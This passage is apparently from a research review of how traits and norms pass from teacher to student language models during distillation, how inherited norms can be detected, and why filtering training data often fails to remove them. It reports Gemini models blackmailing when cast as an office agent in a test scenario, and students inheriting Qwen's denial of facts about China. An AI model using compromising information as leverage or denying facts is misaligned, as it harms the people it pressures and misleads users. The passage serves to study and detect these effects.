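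Nief and colleagues found that transfer rises and then falls as the LoRA rank increases. In Qwen, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Neither transferred when the researchers trained all the weights, so they called the effect an artifact of LoRA. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter.

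Both conclusions now look too strong. Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia-160M, a small base model, when they trained all its weights with plain gradient descent. Transfer rises and falls with rank only when every rank uses the same learning rate. When the rate is tuned to each rank and there are enough examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands, preferences pass at every rank and with full fine-tuning. LoRA seems to reduce the amount of data needed. This matters because a developer who builds an assistant from a base model may train all its weights on millions of examples.

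The effect is also fragile because it can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues used Qwen's standard system prompt while training a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher. At rank 32, the student named wolves in 50 percent of answers when they tested it with the same prompt, but in only 13 percent with an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 9 percent. An inherited norm could similarly depend on the prompt a developer used in training.

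### Unrelated models and unfinished ones

Cloud and colleagues' derivation shows why starting from the teacher's initial weights is enough for a student to move a small step toward the teacher, but it doesn't show that transfer requires a shared starting point. Tang and colleagues tested whether it does, using small base models that differ in controlled ways. They trained students under many settings on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal, then counted the students that preferred that animal more strongly than every control student did.

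| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row contains far more such students than chance would produce, so transfer doesn't require shared starting parameters, though they make a very large difference. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary distillation might produce weaker transfer.

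Tang and colleagues also tested copies of the models saved at various points in pretraining. Transfer was weak in the early copies and then rose sharply, at a different point in each model. The early teachers already had a near-perfect preference for their animal, so a weak preference can't explain the weak transfer. The researchers also paired teachers and students from different points and found that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities. Pythia-160M after 85,000 steps, for instance, was a better teacher than student. Multiplying one number for the teacher by one for the student, with a correction for how close together the copies were, accounted for 95 to 98 percent of the variation in transfer among Pythia copies.

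In another test, they replaced every number in the training answers with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues' shuffling result therefore doesn't hold for every model, and a difference in frequency can sometimes carry much of a trait. This is relevant to manners because teachers also differ in how often they hedge or apologise, although hedges and apologies have a meaning that the numbers lack.

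### Small gaps along one direction

Liu and colleagues offer an account of how numbers that look harmless one at a time can change a student. They define the *preference gap* of an answer r to a prompt p as

G = log P(r | p, biased prompt) − average of log P(r | p, neutral prompt)

where P is the probability the model gives to the answer, and the average covers several neutral system prompts. If a list of numbers has a probability of 0.0012 with an owl-loving system prompt and 0.0010 with each neutral one, its gap is log 1.2, or about 0.18.

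The expected gap is never negative, although the gap for a single answer can be. The teacher writes its answers with the biased prompt, so it produces more of the answers that the prompt makes more likely. The expected gap equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the biased and neutral distributions, which is zero only when they are identical.

The student's movement then combines the accumulated push from these gaps, along the direction in which the biased prompt would shift the model, with everything else, including noise. The student drifts towards the trait when the push outgrows the rest. Liu and colleagues state this as a theorem, but it follows almost directly from dividing the movement this way, so the support has to come from measurements.

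Over one training step, an answer's gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far the student moved in that direction. The researchers then sorted the answers into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Part of this increase is expected, because averaging over a group removes the noise in individual answers. In Qwen, groups with larger gaps also produced students with a stronger preference for owls, but this pattern was much weaker in Llama.

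Blank and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying the model's internal activity. They measured the average change that a trait prompt causes in this activity, which gives a *steering vector*. When they added this vector to an unprompted teacher, the teacher generated numbers that passed on the trait. Subtracting the vector from a prompted teacher removed nearly all the transfer. The student had learned a vector closely aligned with its teacher's.

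This could explain why some traits pass and others don't. Qwen's vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change its stated preferences, and no student acquired a preference for those animals. Tang and colleagues are less convinced, because the link between steering and transfer in their models was no longer detectable once they accounted for how strongly the teacher preferred the animal. Blank and colleagues also tested manners of speaking, including cheerfulness, concision and Shakespearean English, and students acquired each one to the extent that its vector could produce it in the original model. A general tone may therefore pass more easily than a context-dependent convention such as taarof, though nobody seems to have tested this with taarof.

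The effect of such a vector on numbers depends on the model, so another model can't easily recover the trait from the numbers. When Liu and colleagues trained students on numbers from an owl-loving Qwen teacher, the Qwen student named owls in 10.4 percent of answers, the Gemma student in 2.1 percent and the Llama student in 1.0 percent. All their other pairings of different models also fell well short of the corresponding same-model result. These hidden patterns are therefore probably not the main reason that censorship passed from Qwen to Llama, or that Gemini 3 Flash acquired traits from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has different starting parameters.

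### Persona inference

In pretraining, a base model learns to predict text written by many kinds of people. On one view, called the persona selection model, fine-tuning mainly selects among characters the model can already imitate, favouring the assistant most likely to have written the training answers. The student then behaves like that character on other subjects too.

In the language of probability,

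P(character | answers) ∝ P(character) × P(answer₁ | character) × P(answer₂ | character) × …

Suppose that two characters, a discreet hotel receptionist and a chatty friend, start out equally probable, and that the receptionist is 1 percent more likely than the friend to give each answer in the corpus. After 1,000 answers, the odds in favour of the receptionist are 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, or about 21,000 to 1. The student might then avoid asking users about their salaries even if the corpus never mentions money. Real evidence would build up more slowly, because answers by one model resemble one another. The formula is an analogy, since the training procedure does not perform this calculation.

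A norm can also pass without leaving even mild traces in the corpus, if pretraining has associated it with something that does appear there. Google DeepMind distinguishes two ways this could happen. The student might recognise a named assistant, for example when it learns to call itself Gemini and adopts what the web says about Gemini. Or it might infer an unnamed character from the answers as a whole.

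In either case, norms that occur together in human writing should pass together. They should also pass between model families, since most families have learned about the same kinds of people. In the best-known example, which doesn't involve a teacher model, models fine-tuned on archaic bird names sometimes adopted the persona of someone from the period when those names were in use, according to work cited by Nief and colleagues. However, Liu and colleagues cite a later study that found this kind of generalization was brittle across settings.

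Other evidence suggests that persona inference is only part of the explanation. If a student inferred a single Gemini character, it should acquire all of that character's traits, but the three traits that Google DeepMind studied behaved differently from one another. In Conmy's work, adding a few hundred of Gemma's answers about China made the student largely honest on the subject. If Qwen's character had governed the student's behaviour, so few answers from another model should have had less effect. The student might have inferred a character who is candid about China but otherwise like Qwen, but an explanation flexible enough to allow this predicts little.

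### Underspecification

No corpus covers every situation. If a student trains on 10,000 answers about mathematics and code, many different ways of responding to a grieving user would be equally consistent with those answers. The training loss would be the same for all of them, so the student's pretraining determines which one it adopts.

Under this explanation, the norm should differ between base models but change little with the teacher. Negative emotion fits this fairly well. In Google DeepMind's experiment, it hardly depended on the teacher, and the Gemini base model showed more of it than Olmo's base model after training on the same data. The researchers suspect that the Olmo prompts left this behaviour open, but they haven't established that.

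When training data leaves a norm underspecified, the student keeps what it already assumed. A norm that survives this way isn't inherited from the teacher, because a control student would have it too. Deleting examples can fail to remove a norm for the same reason. After every mention of weddings is removed from a corpus, a student trained on it still has its existing assumptions about them.

Underspecification can't explain a difference between two students that share a base model and prompts, as some of Conmy's students did. But it may determine where the other mechanisms have the most effect. When the corpus contains no direct examples of how to handle a subject, there is little to counteract a slight tilt from traces or an inferred character. A few hundred clear examples can override that tilt, as Gemma's answers about China seem to have done.

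### The same text affects different students differently

The results so far suggest that no corpus has a fixed power to pass on a norm. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar for ability in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*. They had several base models write text without any prompt and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on about 5 million tokens from each. The student gained most from its own text, then from text by the larger Qwen2.5-7B, and less from text by Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with different training. Text from Llama-3.2-1B helped least and often did harm.

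A Llama student gained no more from Qwen's text than from Llama's own, so Qwen's text wasn't simply better. The text's probability under the student didn't matter either. One corpus from Qwen and one from Llama had almost the same average loss under the Qwen student (9.10 and 9.01 per token), but only the Qwen corpus improved the student's reasoning. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that the two corpora push the student's parameters in different directions, though they didn't measure this.

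The experiments tested mathematics, code and general knowledge, not norms, and a corpus that fails to improve a student's reasoning might still change its social norms. It is safer to infer that the transfer fraction depends on both the teacher and the student. A developer who measures little inheritance in a Llama student can't assume that a Qwen student of the same teacher will inherit as little.

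### Which explanation fits which norm?

The explanations differ most clearly in their predictions about what happens when a researcher changes the teacher, the student's base model or the content of the text.

| Explanation | Does the norm depend on the teacher? | Does it pass to an unrelated base model? | Can it pass through bare numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild traces | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subliminal learning | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
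| Persona inference | Yes | Yes, if the base model has learned about the same character | Probably not |
| Underspecification | No | It comes from the base model itself | It needs no text |

*Manners* are the easiest norms to explain. They appear throughout the text even if it never states them, so a student can learn them through ordinary training. This fits how quickly LLaMA picked up ChatGPT's authoritative tone, even though the two models came from different developers. Subliminal learning might add to the effect when teacher and student share a base model.

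*Cultural defaults* probably pass through a combination of mild traces and underspecification. If a corpus's wedding answers keep mentioning a registry, the student learns directly to assume one. If the corpus contains no weddings, the student's assumptions depend on its pretraining, perhaps tilted toward American customs by American spellings, prices and holidays elsewhere in the text. Persona inference would predict this tilt, because a writer who mentions Thanksgiving is more likely to assume a registry. An experiment could test this by removing every mention of weddings from two teachers' answers and then asking their students about weddings.

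*Political positions* are the hardest case to explain. Censorship passed from Qwen to Llama more strongly than subliminal learning has been shown to work between unrelated models, though how often a model denies facts isn't directly comparable to how often it prefers owls. The remaining explanations are faint political content in the training data, a character the student infers from that data, or both. Conmy's follow-up experiments may point towards political content. If so, a student trained only on the same teacher's mathematics should deny far fewer facts.

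## How can inherited norms be detected?

Researchers can look for an inherited norm in the training data, in the student's answers or inside the student model. Most methods can show that a norm is present, but only a comparison with a control student shows that the choice of teacher caused it. The methods need different kinds of access, so an outsider who can only send questions to a finished model has fewer options than its developer.

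| Method | What it needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Data audit | The training corpus | The corpus expresses the norm |
| Projection onto a trait direction | The corpus and the student's activations | The corpus probably pushes the student towards the norm |
| Comparison with a control student | The base model, the prompts and a second teacher | The choice of teacher changed the norm |
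| Teacher attribution | Answers from the student and from candidate teachers | Which candidate probably wrote the training text |
| Value probe | The student's token probabilities | Which side the student takes by default |
| Weight analysis | The student's parameters before and after training | Which topics or habits training affected |
| Diffing agent | Permission to question two models | The models behave differently |

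### Auditing the corpus

A data audit involves labeling a random sample of the training examples for stance, register (level of formality) or setting. The labels can come from people or a judge model, such as the stance classifier in *Value Drifts*. For the wedding answers, an auditor might record whether each one assumes a gift registry and which country it seems to be set in.

An audit of 3,000 randomly sampled examples works well for common norms, because it estimates any share of the corpus to within about 2 percentage points, but it can easily miss rare content. Conmy's classifier flagged 4 China-sensitive answers among 20,000, and a random sample of 3,000 would have had a 52 percent chance of missing all four. Many of the examples a classifier flags for a rare norm will be mistakes. Suppose 1 percent of answers express the norm, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those but wrongly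 flags 2 percent of the rest. In a sample of 3,000, it would flag 27 answers correctly and 59 wrongly, so someone should read the flagged answers before drawing conclusions.

Even an audit of the whole corpus can't show that a student model won't inherit the teacher's norms. Conmy's student model kept denying facts after he had removed all four flagged answers from the training data.

The amount of training text about a subject is also a poor predictor of its effect on the model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) had GPT-4o-mini label 3,000 examples from the fine-tuning and preference data of an early OLMo model. Between 1.7 and 3.7 percent concerned politics, but the researchers found no sign of politics among the main changes to the model's parameters. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1 percent, yet three of the main changes seemed to concern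 them.

Auditing two teachers' answers to the same prompts is more informative than auditing one teacher's. If 40 percent of one teacher's answers about weddings mention a registry and 10 percent of the other's do, the prompts can't explain the difference, so the developer knows to test the students for that norm.

An auditor can also trace the student's behaviour back to its training data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) describes a study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty that used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document shaped the model's answer to a particular question. The method could find influential text that a keyword search would miss, but it needs the full training data, which few developers publish. It also always ranks some document first, even when the behaviour comes from small contributions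 by thousands of documents.

### Measuring the data with the student's own activations

A model's internal activity can reveal a push in the data that a reader would miss. Researchers first choose a trait, such as deference, and collect pairs of answers that differ in it. The average difference in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while it processes a text) gives a direction, v. When the trait belongs to an assistant's character, researchers often call this direction a *persona vector*. They then compute

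score = average of [a(teacher's answer) − a(student's own answer)] · v

where a(·) stands for the activations on an answer, and the average covers the training prompts. A high score suggests that the corpus will push the student towards the trait. No training is necessary, so a developer can run this check on a corpus before using it.

Sun and colleagues made their predictions about Olmo this way, taking the difference between the better and worse answers in each preference pair. Using only a random 1 percent of the data gave similar predictions. In another test, training on buggy code weakened some of a model's safety-related values. A comparison based only on the text's meaning failed to predict this, while one based on activations had moderate success.

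A single score is hard to interpret, because a trait direction can include general features that almost any dataset would push a model towards. The researchers therefore compared scores across many values. A study of inheritance could compare the scores of two teachers' answers to the same prompts. The method finds only traits that someone has thought to define.

### How many prompts does a comparison need?

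The most direct test is to train a student and a control student, then give both the same prompts. The prompts should be open-ended and should not specify the norm. For example, a request for help with a wedding message shouldn't name a culture.

Suppose the control student assumes a registry in 30 percent of its answers and the student does so in 36 percent. The number of prompts each model needs is about

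n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.30 and 0.36,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2304) / 0.0036 ≈ 960

Detecting a difference of 3 points instead of 6 takes about 3,800 prompts per model. Testing many norms also requires more prompts, because 20 tests at the 5 percent level produce one false alarm on average. A stricter threshold of 0.25 percent for each test would correct for this, but detecting a 6-point difference would then take about 1,800 prompts per model.

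Several answers to one prompt provide less information than the same number of answers to different prompts. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, five of them provide about as much information as 1.7 answers to different prompts.

The calculation also assumes that the two students differ only because of their teachers. But training the same student twice gives different results, because the random seed changes the order of the examples, among other things. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 3 points. With one student per teacher and 960 prompts each, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so a gap of 6 points could easily be chance. Even an unlimited number of prompts would reduce the error only to 4.2 points. Training five students per teacher reduces it to about 2.1. The variation between training runs can be much larger than 3 points,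 as it was for the owl preference in the subliminal learning experiments.

### Identifying the teacher from a finished model

An outsider usually can't train a control student, because the developer hasn't released the base model or the prompts. They may still be able to identify the teacher that wrote the training text. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that needs only answers from the student and from a list of candidate teachers.

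SCOUT replaces each word with a part-of-speech tag and counts sequences of three to five tags. This preserves habits of sentence structure but discards most of the content. In mathematical answers, for example, Llama 3.3 tends to write headings such as "Step 2", Qwen3-8B often begins with "let me", and GPT-OSS-120B drops articles and subjects.

The method works in four steps:

1. Average the counts for each candidate teacher to make a profile, and discard the 15 percent of patterns that vary least between candidates.
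2. Measure the distance between the student's answers and each profile.
3. Subtract the average distance between that profile and the other candidates' answers, then divide by the spread of those distances. This keeps a candidate from winning only because its style is close to everyone's.
4. Name the candidate with the lowest score, or none if the runner-up is too close.

Given a list of four candidate teachers, SCOUT identified the correct one for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. These students had 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. When the true teacher was removed from the list, SCOUT never named any of the remaining candidates. Among students with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it identified the teacher of 18 out of 21.

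The signature can also survive later training. Other groups had further trained two models distilled from DeepSeek R1, mostly with reinforcement learning. SCOUT traced all 12 of the resulting models to R1 from a list of ten candidates. Olmo 3's patterns moved towards R1's during supervised fine-tuning, and the shift remained after preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

However, further training on a different teacher's answers can hide the first teacher. The researchers trained 36 students on 800 answers from a second teacher. SCOUT named the second teacher for 29 of them after 80 answers and for all 36 after 200. By the end of a similar experiment, SCOUT could no longer identify the first teacher better than chance, even when the second was removed from the list of possible teachers.

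A teacher is also harder to identify when the candidates include closely related models. In another test, SCOUT picked R1 as the teacher of all seven students, but of only one after the researchers added six other R1-trained models to the candidates. A method that compared each student with its checkpoint from before distillation still picked R1 for six of the seven, but outsiders often lack that checkpoint.

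Identifying a student's teacher doesn't show which norms the student learned. SCOUT detects sentence structure, and a student can learn to write "let me" without learning to deny events in Chinese history. Conmy used a few of Gemma's answers to make a student of Qwen largely honest about China, but SCOUT would probably still identify Qwen as the teacher. SCOUT could also miss a teacher whose politics the student kept, if a second teacher's answers had replaced the first one's sentence patterns. Attribution is most useful for choosing which norms to test.

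### Reading values from probabilities and weights

Questions about values often produce uninformative answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters questions in the style of the World Values Survey. In one setting, Llama refused 30 percent of the questions, and 40 percent of Qwen's answers were a 5 or a 6 on a 10-point scale.

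The researchers therefore wrote 600 scenarios with a forced choice. Instead of asking how important religion is, for example, one scenario asks whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The probe doesn't use the model's written answer. It reads the scores z that the model gives to the letters A and B just before it answers, and converts them into a probability:

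P = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂))

Here z₁ belongs to the more secular option and z₂ to the more traditional one. If z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 1, P is 0.73. The probe can detect a drop from 0.73 to 0.60 even though the model would usually choose the more secular option in both cases, so it could reveal a weak inherited default.

Dang and colleagues also derived directions from the models' activations by contrasting the two options, then added these directions to the activations during new scenarios. This changed the choices of some models more than others. Pushing a model along one cultural dimension also moved it along the other, and the two dimensions are also correlated among people. A student that becomes both more secular and more focused on self-expression may therefore have inherited one change rather than two.

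The researchers checked the scenarios against the answers of 65 Vietnamese respondents. For six of the ten values, direct survey answers were significantly related to choices in the scenarios. The other four need more evidence. A forced choice may still not predict what a model writes in an open conversation.

Weight analysis compares the model's parameters before and after fine-tuning. For a weight matrix W, Zhong and Raghunathan compute the change ΔW and split it into separate directions:

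ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction in which training changed the layer's output, each v is the input pattern that produces that change, and each σ is the size of the change. The researchers took the 20 largest changes in each of two matrices per layer. They ran a million conversations through the model, found the ones that activated each direction most strongly, and had GPT-5.1 describe what those conversations had in common.

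In Qwen2.5 7B, six descriptions mentioned politics, and one concerned mostly Chinese political essays. None of the descriptions for the OLMo and Llama models mentioned politics. Qwen also had 26 directions related to emojis, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. In a later test, Qwen used emojis in half of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. The method correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent user of emojis, but the number of directions was a poor measure of how often the other two used them.

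Weight analysis needs the base model's parameters, and it can find only behaviour that appears in the conversations the researchers run. A direction about political essays also doesn't show which position the model learned. To isolate the teacher's effect, researchers would need to compare the student's parameters with a control student's.

### Agents that search for differences

All of these tests work best when the researcher already suspects a particular norm. Google DeepMind built simple *diffing agents* to find unexpected norms. Each agent is a language model that writes its own prompts, requests up to five answers at a time from each of two models, and has at most ten turns to find a consistent difference. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ.

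The researchers ran agents 50 times on each pair of models to look for differences, then had another model pick the most interesting findings. One agent asked for stories about a brave member of some profession. Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often named them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about both men and women and varied their names. Another agent found that Gemini 3 Pro was more likely than Gemini 2.5 Pro to use emojis for enthusiasm in diary entries and speeches. A developer might well not think to test for either difference. The agents rarely reported a difference between two copies of the same model.

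None of the agents found a social assumption that other researchers had trained into a Gemma model. The model assumed that its user was a woman when answering questions such as what to wear to a wedding. The agents reported that its answers were shorter than the original Gemma's, had less formatting and less often identified the model as an AI. The differences that the researchers checked seemed real. An agent could miss a cultural default in the same way if the student's answers also differ from the control student's in length and layout.

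A fixed set of prompts can cover subjects that an agent might never raise. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two methods for finding differences in models' answers to prompts. One used a language model to propose differences, and the other used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features. The two methods performed about equally well overall but had different strengths.

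Rare norms are hard to find with any of these methods, so Goodfire makes them more common. At each token, its technique calculates

amplified score = score after + α(score after − score before)

where the scores come from the model after and before training, and α sets the amplification. Suppose training raised the probability of a token from 0.1 to 1 percent. With α = 1, the amplified model would choose it about 9 percent of the time. To look for inheritance, one could use the control student as "before" and the student as "after". The technique exaggerates accidental differences too, so anything it finds needs confirmation with the unamplified models.

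### When the judge shares the norm

Many of these tests rely on a judge model to label the answers. If the judge comes from the teacher's family, it may share the norm and label it neutral. Suppose a student assumes a registry in 60 percent of its answers and the control student does so in 30 percent. If the judge overlooks 40 percent of the cases that sound like its own family, it will report 36 percent for the student and still 30 percent for the control. The measured gap shrinks from 30 points to 6, which takes 960 prompts to detect.

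No study in this literature measures that exact error, but several show that judges favour related models. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained students on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students in pairs. The *preference leakage score* is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers in the comparison. If a student wins 60 percent of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40 percent with the other, its average is 50 percent and its score is 20 percent, because 60 is 20 percent more than 50.

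For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

| Judge's relation to the teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher was itself a student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias score was close to zero in the comparison between GPT-4o's and Llama's students, so the bias isn't universal. Across the question types, the score was higher for subjective questions than for those with a definite answer, which suggests that judgments of social norms may be more affected. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students, but a small classifier could tell the three groups of students apart 82 percent of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for the GPT–Gemini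 comparison fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, so much of the bias seems to come from style.

A careless analysis can mistake the quality of a model's answers for bias in the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four families of models. Their Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers much more than other models' answers, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest. A fairer comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0 percent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the other judges, a bias of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and adjusting for human ratings of the answers didn't reduce it.

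*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar bias in medicine, where judge models ranked answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than other judges did. But this average included each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how much of the bias extends to related models.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a counterexample. Its judges scored models' selections, which reveal less about a model's style than prose does. The judges stopped favoring their own selections when they didn't know who had made them, but authorship labels changed the scores even when the labels were false. Researchers should therefore remove labels and other explicit signs of authorship before judging, though ordinary prose will still carry the model's style.

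Judges can differ in values as well as taste. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten open reward models, which score answers during training. The models differed significantly along several dimensions of human value, and the paper traces these differences to the language models that the reward models were built from. A judge can therefore carry a social norm even if nobody trained it to judge by that norm.

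Using judges from several model families reduces the influence of any one of them. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5 percent of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Each judge should also see every pair of answers in both orders, because 55.4 percent of judgements in that study reversed when the answers were swapped. But a mixed panel can still miss a norm that all its members share, such as assuming that there will be a gift registry.

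Human raters from the culture concerned are the best check on whether a model's answers follow that culture's norms. An Iranian rater can tell whether a polite answer follows taarof, the Iranian code of ritual politeness, which a general politeness classifier largely failed to do. Raters disagree with each other, so a study should use several and report how often they agree. In Awuni and colleagues' study, two trained raters gave the same verdict on only two-thirds of the answer pairs.

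Human ratings are expensive, but researchers can use a small set of them to correct a judge model. Li and colleagues tried this on answers by students of GPT-4, with GPT-4 as the judge. Calibration on a separate set of examples reduced their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, while changing the judge's instructions didn't help. Removing the answers' style would be a poor remedy in a study of politeness, since it could erase the norm the judge is supposed to measure.

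## Does filtering the training data remove them?

A developer who finds an unwanted norm in a teacher's answers will usually first consider *filtering*, or deleting the training examples that a classifier or judge model flags. Filtering takes few resources, and anyone can check what it removed. According to Anthropic, developers commonly combine distillation with filtering to improve a model's alignment or abilities. SFT data also looks like the right place to intervene, at least for Gemini, because Google DeepMind found that reinforcement learning adds little to Gemini's safety-relevant properties.

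Filtering stops a student from copying the deleted answers, but it removes a norm only if the norm sits in particular examples and someone can identify them. Conmy's censorship result casts doubt on that condition, since his student kept denying facts after he deleted the few answers about China. Experiments on emotion, blackmail and the habits of AI agents test it more directly, and most of them count against it.

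### Google DeepMind's teacher swap

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated why filtering SFT data often works less well than expected. The team studied the three traits introduced earlier, all of which Gemini 3 Flash has after SFT and Olmo 3 lacks. For date confusion, the team used 800 prompts to have the model summarise documents dated 2026, and measured the share of responses in which it doubted the year. For blackmail, the model played an office agent that could use compromising information as leverage, and the team measured the share of runs in which it did. A judge model rated negative emotion from 0 to 10.

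The first step was the teacher comparison described earlier, in which the base version of Gemini 3 Flash trained on 10,000 Olmo prompts with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, two other models or the Olmo corpus. Date confusion and blackmail depended on which source the answers came from, but negative emotion didn't. So the answers were the main cause of the first two traits, and the next step was to find out which answers were responsible.

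The researchers first mixed answers from Gemini and the Olmo corpus at random. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the mix, which suggests that many answers each contributed a little. The results for blackmail were noisier, and a smaller share of Gemini's answers was enough to produce it.

They then guessed which prompts might matter. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date, and for 540, at least one involved role-play. They trained four students for each set. The table shows the result for date confusion with the date prompts. Blackmail followed the same pattern with the role-play prompts.

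| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Does the student have the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo corpus's answers | Yes |
| Deleted | Olmo corpus's answers | No |
| Olmo corpus's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |

Replacing Gemini's answers to about 7 percent of the prompts removed date confusion, but deleting those prompts changed almost nothing. The researchers report a similar failure when they filtered Gemini's own SFT data for negative emotion, and they describe neighbouring behaviour as leaking in to fill the gap.

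They also tried other sets of prompts, such as those where either model refused. None of these affected date confusion more than its size would predict, but almost all affected blackmail. In one run, Gemini answered only 89 prompts, all from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, and the rest of the data came from the Olmo corpus. Blackmail still increased, although Gemini's answers made up less than 1 percent of the data.

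The researchers think that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to role-play, and that students pick up this inclination. If so, a student could learn it from answers that contain no blackmail, which a filter for blackmail would not catch. Differences in ability complicate the blackmail result, because Olmo 3 hardly ever identified the opportunity for blackmail in its reasoning. But the Gemini student trained on the Olmo corpus identified the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students, and was the least likely to blackmail when it did.

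### Why replacing works when deleting doesn't

A simple model with invented numbers reproduces the pattern in the table. Suppose a student's behaviour on questions about dates reflects a weighted average of all its training answers, and each answer that mentions a date counts 30 times as much as any other. The 734 answers that mention a date then have a total weight of 22,020, and the other 9,266 have a total weight of 9,266.

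If Gemini wrote every answer, its share of the average is 100 percent. Deleting the date answers leaves it at 100 percent, because Gemini also wrote everything that remains. If another teacher answers the date prompts, Gemini's share becomes

9,266 / (22,020 + 9,266) ≈ 0.30

If Gemini answers only the date prompts, its share is 0.70. The model also predicts that random mixing will change the trait in proportion to the mix. This prediction fits the results for date confusion well, but fits those for blackmail less well.

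Deletion can fail in this way only if Gemini's other answers carry some of the trait. Filtering is based on the assumption that they don't. Several mechanisms discussed earlier could explain how they carry it, but Google DeepMind's researchers say they still don't know which examples, or which features of those examples, are responsible.

For the same reason, deleting answers is a poor way to search for a trait's cause. If any large enough group of Gemini's answers can produce the trait, removing one small group will have no visible effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the group doesn't contribute to the trait. Replacing answers also keeps the prompts the same, so a change in the student can't come from training on different topics.

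However, the filter in this experiment deleted every prompt where a date came up, even when Gemini's answer treated the date normally. A filter that removed only expressions of doubt would have kept the normal answers, which might have counteracted the trait. Conmy's experiment on emotion used this more selective kind of filter.

### A second filter for negative emotion

Conmy repeated the work with models that anyone can download. In his emotion experiment, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B, which is unusually prone to expressing distress, and the student was the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. The teacher answered 20,000 prompts from the same mix as in his censorship experiment. Generating the answers cost about $3 and training a student cost about $30, excluding filtering.

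A judge model rated the negative emotion in each training example from 0 to 10, and Conmy deleted the 1,011 examples rated 1 or higher. He then tested the student by repeatedly telling it that it was wrong, and a judge rated the most negative remark in each of its replies. The student still averaged 0.68. In one reply it wrote, "My mind is going around the drain."

The judge might have missed some examples, so Conmy ran it several times with different settings and deleted everything that any run had flagged. This wider filter removed 1,988 examples, nearly twice as many as the first, but the average fell only to 0.63, and the ranges across training runs overlapped. Of the 977 additional deletions, 93 percent had never received a rating above 2, so the first filter had already caught nearly all the strong examples. Both students remained well above a control student taught by Llama 3.1 70B.

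The score of 0.68 out of 10 is low and comes mostly from mild remarks rated 1 or 2. The student's worst outbursts were also much less intense than its teacher's. The student therefore picked up a slight tendency to complain despite the filtering, not Gemma's full distress. Conmy also ruled out the possibility that students of Gemma complain more only because they write longer replies, since they scored higher than the control student per character too.

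His result differs from Google DeepMind's, where negative emotion hardly depended on the teacher. Gemma 3 is an extreme case, and the teachers in Google DeepMind's experiment may have been too similar to each other to show the effect of a more distressed teacher. The two experiments also used different base models. Students can evidently inherit negative emotion from a teacher, but this doesn't happen with every combination of teacher and student.

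### Deleting and rewriting role-play

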